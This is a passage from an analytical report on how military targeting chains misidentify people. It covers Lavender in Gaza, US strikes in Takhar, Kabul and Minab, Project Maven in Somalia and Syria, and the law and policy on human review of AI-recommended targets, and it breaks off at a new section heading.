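The 3,700 errors implied by the sample are people wrongly flagged, which is different from the number killed. The army did not bomb everyone on the list, some of those it tried to kill survived, and a strike on one wrongly marked man could kill a dozen of his relatives. Estimating the deaths would require knowing how many of the marked people the army attacked, and the officers' accounts of this are hard to reconcile. B. spoke of killing thousands of people. Another officer, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the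 first week or two of the war, yet the army reportedly approved Lavender for general use about two weeks in. Abraham told The New Yorker that automated strikes on family homes were most common during the first two months.

The army could have found many of its errors by checking the results of its strikes. In previous wars, Israeli intelligence checked after such a strike whether the target was dead and how many civilians had died with him, partly by listening to relatives' phone calls. The officers said that the army dropped this check for junior militants marked by AI, to save time. They learned from the air force whether the building had blown up, then moved on to the next name. The army therefore could not tell whether the 90% accuracy figure was still correct after the threshold changed, or how often the man it wanted had been in the house. Eleven officers involved in choosing targets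 told Kingsley that even when the army did review a strike, it rarely tried to count the civilian dead. The military said in late 2024 that a panel was investigating hundreds of strikes. The panel's files could supply some of the missing numbers if investigators established who had been in each house.

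## American strikes reconstructed afterwards

Journalists, researchers and military inspectors have reconstructed a few American strikes closely enough to find the step that went wrong. In Takhar, Afghanistan, in 2010, US forces misidentified the person using a phone. In Kabul in 2021 they misread what a driver was doing, and in Minab, Iran, in 2026 they used an outdated record of a building's use. Each time, people had hours, days or years to notice the error, far longer than the 20 seconds one Israeli officer said he spent on each target in Gaza.

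### Takhar: one phone and two men

On September 2, 2010, American aircraft attacked a convoy of election campaigners in Takhar province. ISAF, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, said the strike had killed Muhammad Amin, the Taliban's shadow deputy governor of the province. In *The Takhar attack*, a report for the Afghanistan Analysts Network, Clark (2011) found that the dead man was Zabet Amanullah, a former Taliban commander who had laid down his arms in 2001.

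Clark interviewed survivors, witnesses, police, senior Afghan officials and senior officers in the special forces unit that carried out the attack. The research also included an interview with Muhammad Amin, who was alive in Pakistan.

Analysts began by monitoring phone calls to work out who belonged to the network of Amin, a real Taliban official. They came to believe that Amin had taken over a SIM card in Kabul that he had been calling, and that he had begun to call himself Zabet Amanullah. The SIM card's user was in fact a different man, Zabet Amanullah, who was giving his own name. The analysts now had a single file that combined Amin's role with Amanullah's phone.

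After that, the chain worked as intended. The unit followed the phone it meant to follow and killed the man it had been tracking. Each time he gave his name as Zabet Amanullah, the analysts could take it as a sign that Amin was using his alias. But they were just as likely to hear that name if the phone belonged to the real Amanullah. The likelihood ratio was therefore 1, and by Bayes' rule hearing the name should not have changed the odds that the man was Amin.

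The officers explained that they had been targeting the phones, not the name. A reviewer who checked where the phone went and whom it called would have found nothing wrong, because a former commander may well still talk to old comrades. To discover the mistake, somebody had to ask whether Zabet Amanullah was a separate person, and plenty of people in Takhar could have confirmed that he was. Clark warns that this can happen when forces act on phone monitoring with almost no information from human sources.

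The US military maintained that Amin and Amanullah were the same man and that it had killed the right person. General David Petraeus, who commanded ISAF, told the American television series Frontline that days of continuous surveillance, backed by other intelligence, had left no doubt about the dead man's identity. Watching a man for days can show where he goes and whom he meets, but it is weak evidence of his name if the watchers start with the wrong one. The military has not published the other intelligence, so outsiders cannot judge it, but it would have to be very strong to outweigh an interview with a living Muhammad Amin.

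The strike also killed people travelling with Amanullah. Clark asks whether being close to a man on the American target list was enough to turn a presumed civilian into a presumed combatant. If it was, a single wrong link between a phone and a name could cause everybody in the convoy to be wrongly presumed combatants.

### Kabul: eight hours of watching a white car

On August 29, 2021, an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in the courtyard of a house in Kabul. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport, and the military believed the Corolla's driver was about to carry out another attack. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children (Crootof, 2026, *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*).

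The military had intelligence that Islamic State would use a white Corolla, and was watching a building it thought the group was using. When a white Corolla stopped there, a drone began to follow it. The Corolla is one of the most common cars in Kabul, so the match to the intelligence was weak from the start. The drone tracked the car for about eight hours without losing it. In that time the team saw men load heavy containers into the car, and took the containers for explosives. Security camera footage obtained by The New York Times showed Ahmadi and his colleagues filling containers with water.

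The Air Force inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reported in November 2021 that the strike resulted from errors in carrying it out, combined with poor communication and *confirmation bias*, the tendency to interpret new information as support for what one already believes. The team believed it was watching a bomber, so it read ordinary errands as preparations for an attack.

The odds form of Bayes' rule shows how much damage this can do. Suppose the odds that this was the right car were 1 to 20 when the drone began to follow it, and the team saw one ambiguous act an hour for eight hours, such as a stop or the loading of something heavy. If the team judged each act to be twice as likely from a bomber as from an ordinary driver, the odds would rise by a factor of 2⁸, or 256. The team would then be 93% sure that it had the right car. But if an aid worker makes just as many stops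 and carries just as many heavy things, each act has a strength of 1, and the chance is still about 5%. (All these figures are invented.)

Unlike the officers in Gaza, the reviewers in Kabul had hours of live video of the person himself. Said found that the footage showed a child at the house about two minutes before the launch. He thought the child was easy to miss unless one was looking for it, and the people watching were looking for a bomb. He recommended procedures to reduce confirmation bias, such as having somebody in the room whose job is to challenge the team's interpretation.

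Earlier strikes went wrong in a similar way. Pentagon files obtained by The New York Times describe a 2015 strike in Ramadi, Iraq, on a building into which a man had dragged an "unknown heavy object", which was in fact a child, who died. In Mosul in 2017, a warplane hit a car carrying a couple and their two children, who were fleeing the fighting. The military had believed it was a car bomb.

More time might not have helped in Kabul. If the team had kept misreading one act an hour, four more hours would have raised its confidence from 93% to more than 99%.

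### Minab: a school on the list of naval targets

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary US military investigation had found the United States responsible. US forces had been attacking an adjacent base of the Revolutionary Guards' navy, which had once included the school building.

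Counts of the dead differ. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Iran's ambassador to the United Nations in Geneva told Reuters (2026) that 150 students had died. A letter from senators (U.S. Senate, 2026) cites reports that at least 175 people died, about 120 of them children. Human Rights Watch (2026) reviewed lists with dozens of victims' names and could immediately match some to details on body bags and caskets.

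The records were wrong here because the building's entry in the target database was not updated after the building changed. No software had to match a face or a phone. The table combines accounts of the sequence from American newspapers, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

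| Date | At the site | In American records |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Building and base share one compound | Part of a naval base |
| By 2016 | A fence divides them, and the building has its own entrance | No change |
| 2019 | An intelligence analyst notices the changes | The note stays in a separate tool |
| Later years | A school | Reviewers approve the old entry |
| February 2026 | The missile strike | Officers take coordinates from the old data |

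The New York Times found satellite images that showed the changes. The watchtowers near the building were gone, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were blue and pink. The school also had a website, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

The imagery used for the target was seven years old, according to reporting that The Decoder cites. That would date it to about 2019, some three years after the fence went up, so its age cannot be the whole explanation. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, points to another cause, which is that reviewers would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military unless they compared a current picture with older ones. A reviewer who checked only that the naval base was still there would have correctly concluded that it was.

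The Los Angeles Times reported that an analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database, MIDB. The people choosing targets never received the note. According to the newspaper's account, relayed by The Decoder, MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been linked to MIDB.

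Several organisations might still have caught the error. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps to develop targets, sent the building's details to US Central Command with a code that marked it as military. Central Command's officers were responsible for checking what they received. Intelligence officers are supposed to update the agency's old data with images or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. According to Albergotti, reviewers would also have checked the targets again in the days before the strike. Nobody has publicly explained why none of these checks caught the error.

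### Approving the same record again

In a letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, Senator Tim Kaine complains that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" after the analyst had raised concerns (Kaine, 2026). Passing several reviews does not necessarily strengthen the evidence for a target, because that depends on what each reviewer looked at.

Suppose that 95 of every 100 old entries on a target list are still correct, so the odds that any one is correct are 19 to 1. A reviewer who checks an entry only against the database it came from will approve it whether the building is still a base or has become a school, so the approval doesn't change the odds. After five such approvals, one entry in 20 is still wrong.

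Now suppose that five reviewers each use a new and independent source. Each catches half of the wrong entries and wrongly rejects 5% of the correct ones, so a correct entry is 1.9 times as likely to be approved as a wrong one (95% versus 50%). Five approvals multiply the odds that an entry is correct by 1.9⁵, or about 25, so about one in 470 entries approved by all five is wrong.

Without new evidence, an old entry becomes less reliable. If 1% of sites change their use each year, almost 10% of the entries will be wrong after ten years, however often somebody has approved them. An officer who sees a recent approval date may well think the information is recent too.

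One note from someone who has looked at the site can outweigh any number of these approvals. Suppose analysts write such a note about 80% of the buildings that have become civilian and 1% of those that are still military. A note then divides the odds that the entry is right by 80, from 19 to 1 to about 1 to 4, so the building is probably civilian. More approvals based on the old database would not change that.

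The same thing happened in 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. According to The New York Times, the CIA had wrongly identified the building as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and military planners assumed the CIA had verified it. American officials later said that several of their databases still listed the embassy at its old location. Checking one database against another therefore could not have revealed the mistake.

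### Warnings that commanders reportedly bypassed

In Minab, the software apparently did issue warnings. Three sources told CNN that senior officers received messages that the intelligence behind the list was gathered years earlier and "needed to be re-vetted" (Reed, 2026, *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*). The alerts were built into the platform the Pentagon uses to develop targets. According to Cohen, two of the sources said that commanders went ahead for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike.

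These sources are anonymous, and the Pentagon has not confirmed their account. If the account is right, the failure was the opposite of automation bias, because people overrode a machine's correct warning.

However, an alert about old data is much weaker evidence than the analyst's note. If the same alert appeared on hundreds of entries, most of them still correct, it would not have singled out the school. Commanders could only have used it to decide which entries to recheck. If 1,000 old entries needed two hours each, a hundred analysts could recheck them all in 20 working hours, or about two and a half days. That would have been a short delay for a list compiled over decades, if enough analysts were free.

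US procedures also include an optional step called target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. One former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether this included vetting.

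### Whether AI was to blame

Many people suspected AI after the strike. Officers planned attacks with Palantir's Maven Smart System, which incorporated Anthropic's language model, Claude. The system reportedly suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.

Investigators considered whether AI or other software had caused the mistake. Officials told The New York Times that this was unlikely and that the strike probably resulted from a human error common in wartime. Albergotti's sources, who were former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, also blamed humans. The naval base was a fixed site that had probably been on a list for years, whereas the military mainly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. AI might have prevented the strike, because a program that compared old and new satellite images, or simply searched the internet, could have found the school.

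Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) says that asking whether AI misidentified the school is too narrow. It accepts that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence, but argues that AI systems amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which officers and lawyers make judgements. The volume of strikes gives this argument some support. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, about 340 a day, according to White House figures in Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. When software can prepare that many strikes, an army can use far more of its old entries before anyone has time to recheck them.

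Nobody has shown that this is what happened to the school. The rush that CNN's sources described could have come from the commanders' plan for the opening day, with or without Maven. The Belgrade case also shows that a slow pace does not guarantee that a strike will hit the right target, since the embassy strike was the only one the CIA organised in that war.

There seems to be better evidence that the records were neglected than that the pace had an effect. After the Belgrade strike, the CIA's director told Congress that database upkeep had suffered because staff were overstretched. Jack Shanahan, a retired general, was the first head of Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the Maven Smart System. Discussing Minab with the Los Angeles Times, he called targeting a moribund career field and said that he could barely find people to do the work as early as 2017. He also said there was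 no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

### The report that has not appeared

The Pentagon appointed a general from outside Central Command to investigate. Members of Congress said the general submitted a first version of the report in April 2026. By July, the military had still not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. Sources told Cohen that Central Command had also restricted access to the interviews with those involved, so commanders still choosing targets in Iran could not learn from them. A US official replied that the investigation was meant to replace the usual review, and that it had taken longer because the failures went back years.

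President Trump first blamed Iran for the strike. In July he accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake could have caused it, but doubted that any report could be conclusive. AP (2026) reported that senators tried to withhold part of Hegseth's travel budget until Congress received the findings. In October, Hegseth's advisers told staff that the report would not be published until after the November 3 elections at the earliest, according to a Bloomberg story relayed by Crust News in *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). By early December there was still no news of its release.

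The account above therefore rests on preliminary findings, leaks and satellite images. The claim that the record was outdated is well supported, because several news organisations reported it from their own sources and the images show how the site changed. Only CNN's three sources support the claim that warnings were bypassed.

### Project Maven in Somalia

Any effect of AI on the accuracy of strikes should be easier to see across many strikes than in one. In November 2026, the monitoring group Airwars and The Intercept published an attempt to find such an effect in Somalia, where Project Maven arrived in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) takes the arrival date from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. At the time, Maven used computer vision to pick out people, vehicles and other objects in drone video.

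Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives Airwars' counts for the two years on either side of that date. Deaths per strike can be calculated from those counts.

| | Before Maven | After Maven |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to the US | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

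Civilian deaths more than tripled, but most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the higher rate accounts for about 19 of the 54 additional deaths. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from roughly 9 in 64 to 31 in 153. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time.

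The US government also changed its rules at about the same time, in March 2017, when President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of "active hostilities". Under President Obama, US forces could generally attack only those suspected members of the armed group al-Shabaab who threatened the United States, but now they could attack anyone they judged to be a member, according to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*. The government also dropped a requirement for near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes.

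Looser rules would probably increase both the number of strikes and the share that went wrong, even without Maven. They also make the comparison less clear, because they applied for about eight of the 24 months counted as "before Maven". The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter* reports that a drone analyst who served there in 2018 said that strikes in Afghanistan normally had to pass five checks, while fewer applied in Africa, and that there was "almost no quality control on the vetting".

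The death counts depend on which reports Airwars includes. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives a minimum of 91 civilian deaths from declared or likely American actions since 2007, fewer than the 104 in the four years of the comparison, so the comparison presumably includes some less certain reports. Airwars also took much of its information on the years before 2019 from another organisation, so part of the change could come from differences in how the two organisations collected reports.

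Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, acknowledges that other factors contributed and concludes only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This is a fair reading of the figures, which do not show that Maven increased harm either. To separate Maven's effect from the other factors, researchers would need to compare strikes that used it with strikes that did not, under the same rules, and the Pentagon rarely says which strikes used it. A Palantir spokesperson replied that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war, but the published reply includes no figures that would test this.

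The available figures for Maven's accuracy do not cover Somalia. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Manson's book gives similarly low figures for the first models in new terrain. Maven may have done better in Somalia, because its developers first trained it on thousands of hours of drone video from there. Like the hypothetical army's 10% error rate, the 60% figure does not show how many of the objects Maven flagged were misidentified.

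### Barisha: a vehicle that people had missed

Maven is known to have played a part in a strike in October 2019, during the American raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. US forces directed most of their surveillance at Baghdadi's compound. Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it.

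The three men inside were farm workers on their way home from an olive press, according to Barakat, who survived. The attack killed his two friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his account of civilian harm. It opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, but never released the results.

If Barakat is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the error came at the next step, when someone decided that the people in it were a threat. The only evidence the detection gave the commander for this was that they were close to the raid. This is much the same inference from proximity that worried Clark in Takhar.

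Better detection can therefore lead to more misidentifications, as a longer target list does, even if the commander judges each vehicle as accurately as before. Detecting more vehicles could also save lives by showing commanders civilians they would otherwise have hit.

The US military has occasionally disclosed that Maven played a part in strikes. In 2024 Central Command's chief technology officer said that the programme had helped to identify targets in Iraq and elsewhere in the region, which Airwars notes was the first such statement about individual strikes. Reports said that the strikes in Iraq killed up to three civilians, and the Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty. Neither number shows whether Maven misidentified anything, because a bystander can die in an attack on a correctly identified target.

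### Why the cases give no error rate

Investigators chose these strikes because there were signs that something had gone wrong, and nobody has examined apparently successful strikes as carefully.

The investigators also needed evidence that most strikes do not leave behind. In Takhar, the man whom the military said it had killed was alive to be interviewed. In Kabul, security cameras and reporters were close by, and in Minab there were years of satellite images and more than a hundred dead children. If the missile in Minab had hit an empty warehouse that had once been a barracks, the same database error would probably have gone unnoticed.

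Official counts do not show how often targets were misidentified. In May 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told senators there was one active civilian casualty investigation from 13,629 munitions used in Iran. The Intercept (2026) reports that officials expected hundreds of cases, and that the command's civilian harm team had shrunk from ten people to one. Cooper's figures give a rate of 0.007% open investigations per munition, which would be the same whether 1% or 10% of the targets had been misidentified.

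Even a completed inquiry may not classify a strike as an error. According to The Intercept (2023), the Pentagon accepted that a drone strike in Somalia in April 2018 had killed a woman and a child, but found that the personnel had followed standard procedures. That finding does not establish how often strikes that follow procedure kill the wrong people.

Counts of civilian deaths cannot be used to calculate how often US forces misidentified people, even where the number of strikes is known. The Rainforest Journalism Fund cites an Airwars estimate that more than 91,000 American airstrikes in seven conflicts killed up to 48,308 civilians over 20 years. The upper figure is equivalent to about one death for every two strikes, but it includes bystanders as well as people US forces had misidentified.

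To estimate an error rate, investigators would have to draw a random sample of all strikes, including those with no complaint, and find out who or what had been at each site. The sample could be fairly small. If they checked 300 of the 13,000 targets in Iran and found no misidentifications, they could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%, though that could still mean up to 130 misidentified targets.

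## What law and policy ask of the human reviewer

The law of war regulates what people must do before they attack, but it sets no maximum error rate for strikes. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires everyone who plans or decides on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not a civilian or a civilian object, such as a home or a school. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. If there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 requires attackers to treat that person as one.

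### Verification and doubt

Unlike the duty to verify, which applies whether or not anybody has doubts, the presumption of civilian status protects a person only if somebody notices a reason for doubt. An identification chain tends to hide such reasons. In the earlier example, an analyst was only 60% sure whose phone it was, but the approving officer saw a precise coordinate on a map, with no sign of the analyst's uncertainty.

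"Feasible" means roughly what is practicable in the circumstances, including the time available and the danger to the attacker's own troops. A platoon under fire can check far less than a headquarters planning a strike for next week. The duty covers the whole process, so a 20-second approval could be lawful if other people had already verified the target properly. According to the officers who described Lavender, nobody was required to do that verification for suspected junior militants. If they are right, and the army had time to consult another source, it did not do everything feasible. The army says its analysts must examine each target independently, which would largely meet the duty if they did it.

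More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Britain, France and Germany. The United States, Israel and Iran have not, but they are also bound by customary law, and Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike, counts the duty to verify as part of customary law. In a 2006 ruling on targeted killings, Israel's Supreme Court said that the army needs thoroughly verified information about a suspect's identity and activities, and that an independent investigation after a strike must examine whether the army identified the right person. An army that does not find out who died can hardly meet the second requirement.

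The Pentagon's Law of War Manual used to state that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt. Since July 2023, the revised manual has told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives.

The manual gives no figure for how strong that information must be. In the report's first example, a flag from the software raised the chance that a man was a fighter from 1% to 48%. One could say the flag "indicates" that he is a fighter, although he is still slightly more likely not to be. Article 50 seems to protect him more clearly, since so much doubt remains. But it cannot mean that any doubt rules out an attack, because then hardly any attack would be lawful. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that the rule applies only if substantial doubt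 remains after commanders have assessed the information they have.

### How certain is certain enough

Military rules often express the standard in words. NATO and many American rules of engagement require "reasonable certainty" that a target is a valid military one. President Obama's 2013 guidance for strikes outside war zones required "near certainty" that the target was present and that no civilians would be hurt. Near certainty is the stricter standard, but states have never agreed on a percentage for either.

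The choice of percentage would make a large difference. The table assumes, as before, that one person in 100 is a fighter and that every approval only just meets the standard.

| Certainty required | Wrong names per 1,000 approved | Strength of evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 99 |
| 75% | 250 | 297 |
| 90% | 100 | 891 |
| 95% | 50 | 1,881 |
| 99% | 10 | 9,801 |

One careful officer could take "reasonable certainty" to mean 75% and another 95%, and the second would need evidence more than six times as strong. They could also disagree about whether the percentage applies to each step or to the whole recommendation. If an officer is 95% certain of a man's role, 95% certain that the phone is his and 95% certain that the location is current, the chance that all three are right is only 86%. To be 95% certain of the whole recommendation, the officer would need to be about 98.3% certain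 at each step.

The best argument for stating the acceptable level of error as a number is that the software already uses a numerical threshold to flag people. If lawyers and commanders don't say how much error is acceptable, the engineer or junior officer who sets that threshold will in effect decide for them. A stated number could also be checked against a sample of approved targets, whereas nobody can measure whether a unit has been "reasonably certain".

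However, an officer usually has no reliable way to calculate the probability in a single case, because the base rate is a guess and a score of 90 does not necessarily mean a 90% chance. A single threshold would also have to cover very different situations. Soldiers who wait for 95% certainty that an approaching man is armed may be killed before they reach it. That threshold may be far too low for a man asleep at home whom the army could watch for another day.

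A numerical threshold for certainty could even weaken the duty to verify. Suppose the threshold is 90%, and an officer who is 92% certain could settle the matter with one phone call. The officer may see no reason to call, but Article 57 still requires it because it is feasible.

These objections are strongest when the number applies to a single strike. They are much weaker against a limit on the share of wrong names a whole procedure may produce. An army could measure that share by sampling and enforce the limit in addition to the duty to verify each target.

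### Minab as a test of the duty to verify

The strike on the school in Minab is a useful test because the officers were not reacting to a sudden threat. The building had stood there for years, and the United States and Israel chose the date of the attack. Just Security finds the strike hard to reconcile with the "everything feasible" standard because the data was years out of date and unclassified satellite images showed a school. It treats the failure to verify as a violation separate from the attack on a civilian building. Human Rights Watch reached a similar conclusion in March 2026, saying the findings could not be reduced to "a blameless mistake" even if nobody had meant to hit a school.

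The defence is that commanders can act only on the information they have. The United States therefore considers an attack lawful if those responsible believed, reasonably and in good faith, that the target was military. The officers may well have sincerely believed this, since the Defense Intelligence Agency had coded the building as military and reviewers had repeatedly approved the entry. Just Security accepts that good faith matters and may reduce an individual's blame, but argues that a sincere belief does not excuse the strike if it was negligent.

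The dispute is then about whether it was reasonable to rely on the code. American doctrine suggests that it was not, because it directs targeting officers to review intelligence from all sources instead of accepting a database label. The reported warnings that the intelligence needed rechecking would further weaken the defence. An officer who has received such a warning cannot claim to have had no reason to check, and would have to show that checking was not feasible.

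The presumption of civilian status did little to protect the school. Article 52 of the protocol extends this presumption to buildings that civilians normally use, and anyone who had seen the painted walls and sports field would have had to apply it. Officers who saw only a military code had no doubt about the building's status, so the presumption did not come into effect. Military lawyers also review targets, but according to Just Security, a legal review based on the same outdated classification would not have revealed the mistake.

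The duty to take care also continues after the first missile. Three missiles hit the compound. After the first, the principal reportedly moved children to a prayer room, which the second missile then struck. Investigators would need to establish whether anyone could see the effects of the first strike in time to stop the others.

Lawyers disagree more about whether the strike was a war crime. The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court and which the United States has not joined, generally requires intent and knowledge. According to Just Security, an error caused by an old database entry falls well short of that standard if nobody in the chain knew the building was a school. Marta Bo, interviewed for the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), agrees that failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime,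 but says that a gross failure can be evidence of intent or recklessness. Bo finds it hard to argue that the officers did not at least consciously accept the risk of hitting civilians.

That seems to go beyond the evidence available when Bo wrote in March. Officers who trust a record because others have approved it may never have thought about the risk. The warnings reported in July, if commanders received them, would be better evidence of recklessness. But someone who is told that a list is old does not learn from this that one building on it is a school.

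Just Security considers a charge of dereliction of duty under American military law more realistic, because prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone intended to hit a school. They would still have to connect the failure to a particular person. When one agency keeps the record, another supplies images and a third picks the target, each can say it relied on the others.

### A directive about weapons

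American policy on human judgement is mostly about weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not specify what level is appropriate or how long a person should spend on a decision.

The directive, as the Federation of American Scientists quoted it when it first appeared in 2012, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. Suppose a program recommends a man as a target, an officer approves the target in 20 seconds, and a pilot bombs the man's house. The program fires nothing, and the directive excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". The bomb may be guided, but a human has formally selected its target,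 so it is at most a semi-autonomous weapon, which is exempt from the directive's review by senior officials. The program could therefore choose almost every target in practice without triggering that review.

The law of war still applies to the people who use such a program, and under the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, staff should exercise appropriate judgement and care with any AI system. But the directive's more practical requirements cover only weapons. They include realistic tests against enemies who try to defeat the system, data sources that staff can audit, and screens that trained operators can readily understand. All of these would help an officer reviewing a list of names.

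Several proposals would close the gap. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend the directive to AI systems "intended to support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about using force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told the magazine this would be a "big change". CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* discusses treating the whole software-driven kill chain as a weapon system.

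The government is also rewriting the directive. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reported that a Pentagon memo in January had "apparently" removed the requirement for human judgement. The directive was still in force on June 5, when President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year after that. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego asked Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision cut back testing or human judgement (Gallego, 2026).

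### Congress and the United Nations

Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal decisions, CNN reported. His statement would be true even if the humans approved everything the software recommended.

In May and June 2026, senators introduced six bills on military AI. Nearly all require some form of human control, but Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) finds that none fully defines it or settles how much time, information and independence a reviewer needs. Some provisions would still affect errors. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would send uncertain results to a human for extra review, much as census offices send doubtful pairs of records to clerks. Senator Adam Schiff's would require tests in settings with a realistic number of civilians.

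Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would require proof that AI systems used to apply force make errors no more often than trained humans. A system that passed this test could still wrongly flag far more people than analysts do, because it can examine a whole population.

The Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on human judgement into its defence bill on June 10, while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

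The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body in the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI on September 16, 2026. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists five witnesses from advocacy groups, research institutes and a university, and none from the Pentagon. After Minab, Human Rights Watch had asked Congress for a hearing on how the military currently distinguishes civilians from combatants. Outside experts could explain the risks but could not provide the military's own account of its checks.

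A UN group of government experts met again in Geneva in September to discuss autonomous weapons. Its draft text combined prohibitions with regulations and emphasised the human role in using force, a structure that Human Rights Watch welcomed in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The group's task was to agree by consensus on elements of a possible instrument, so even after full agreement, states would still have had to negotiate and ratify binding rules.

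Software that only recommends targets could fall outside those rules as well, because the group's subject is weapons. Separate UN exchanges in June dealt with military AI more broadly. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for those exchanges, covers the use of AI in deciding whom to target.

### European rules that describe the check

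Some civilian rules in the European Union define a reviewer's duties in much more detail, but none of them applies to armies at war.

The law on air passenger data requires a person to review each hit individually, and the EU's Court of Justice added conditions in 2022. National authorities must give reviewers objective criteria for judging a hit, record reviews so that others can check them, and prefer the reviewer's conclusion to the software's. The Court also ruled out self-learning software that changes its own criteria, partly because a reviewer might be unable to find out why it had flagged someone. A reviewer who doesn't know the reason for a flag cannot easily look for evidence against it.

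The EU's AI Act goes further for systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other physical features. Under Article 14, nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The act originally set a start date of August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to December 2027 at the latest. Lawmakers can waive the second person for policing, migration and border control, where wrong matches probably matter most, if they consider the requirement disproportionate. The act does not cover military uses.

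The word "separately" matters in that rule because a second person who has seen the first person's answer may follow it. But the article does not require the two people to use different evidence, so both may misread the same blurred photograph.

A third European rule concerns reviewers who have the power to overrule a score but rarely do. SCHUFA, a German company, rates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor rating, and SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score and the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. EU data protection law restricts such decisions and, where it allows them, generally gives people the right to have a human intervene and to contest the result.

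The Court looked at how much the score influenced the outcome, not at who formally made the decision. The House committee's phrase "materially influence" would set a similar test for targeting software. Under that test, a list of names that officers approve in seconds would be considered much more than advice.

However, a reviewer's influence is hard to measure from approval rates alone. If 99% of a program's recommendations are correct, a perfect reviewer will approve 99% of them, and a reviewer who never looks will approve 100%. An auditor who sees only these rates could easily conclude that the two reviewers are equally careful.

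## What a review needs in order to catch errors

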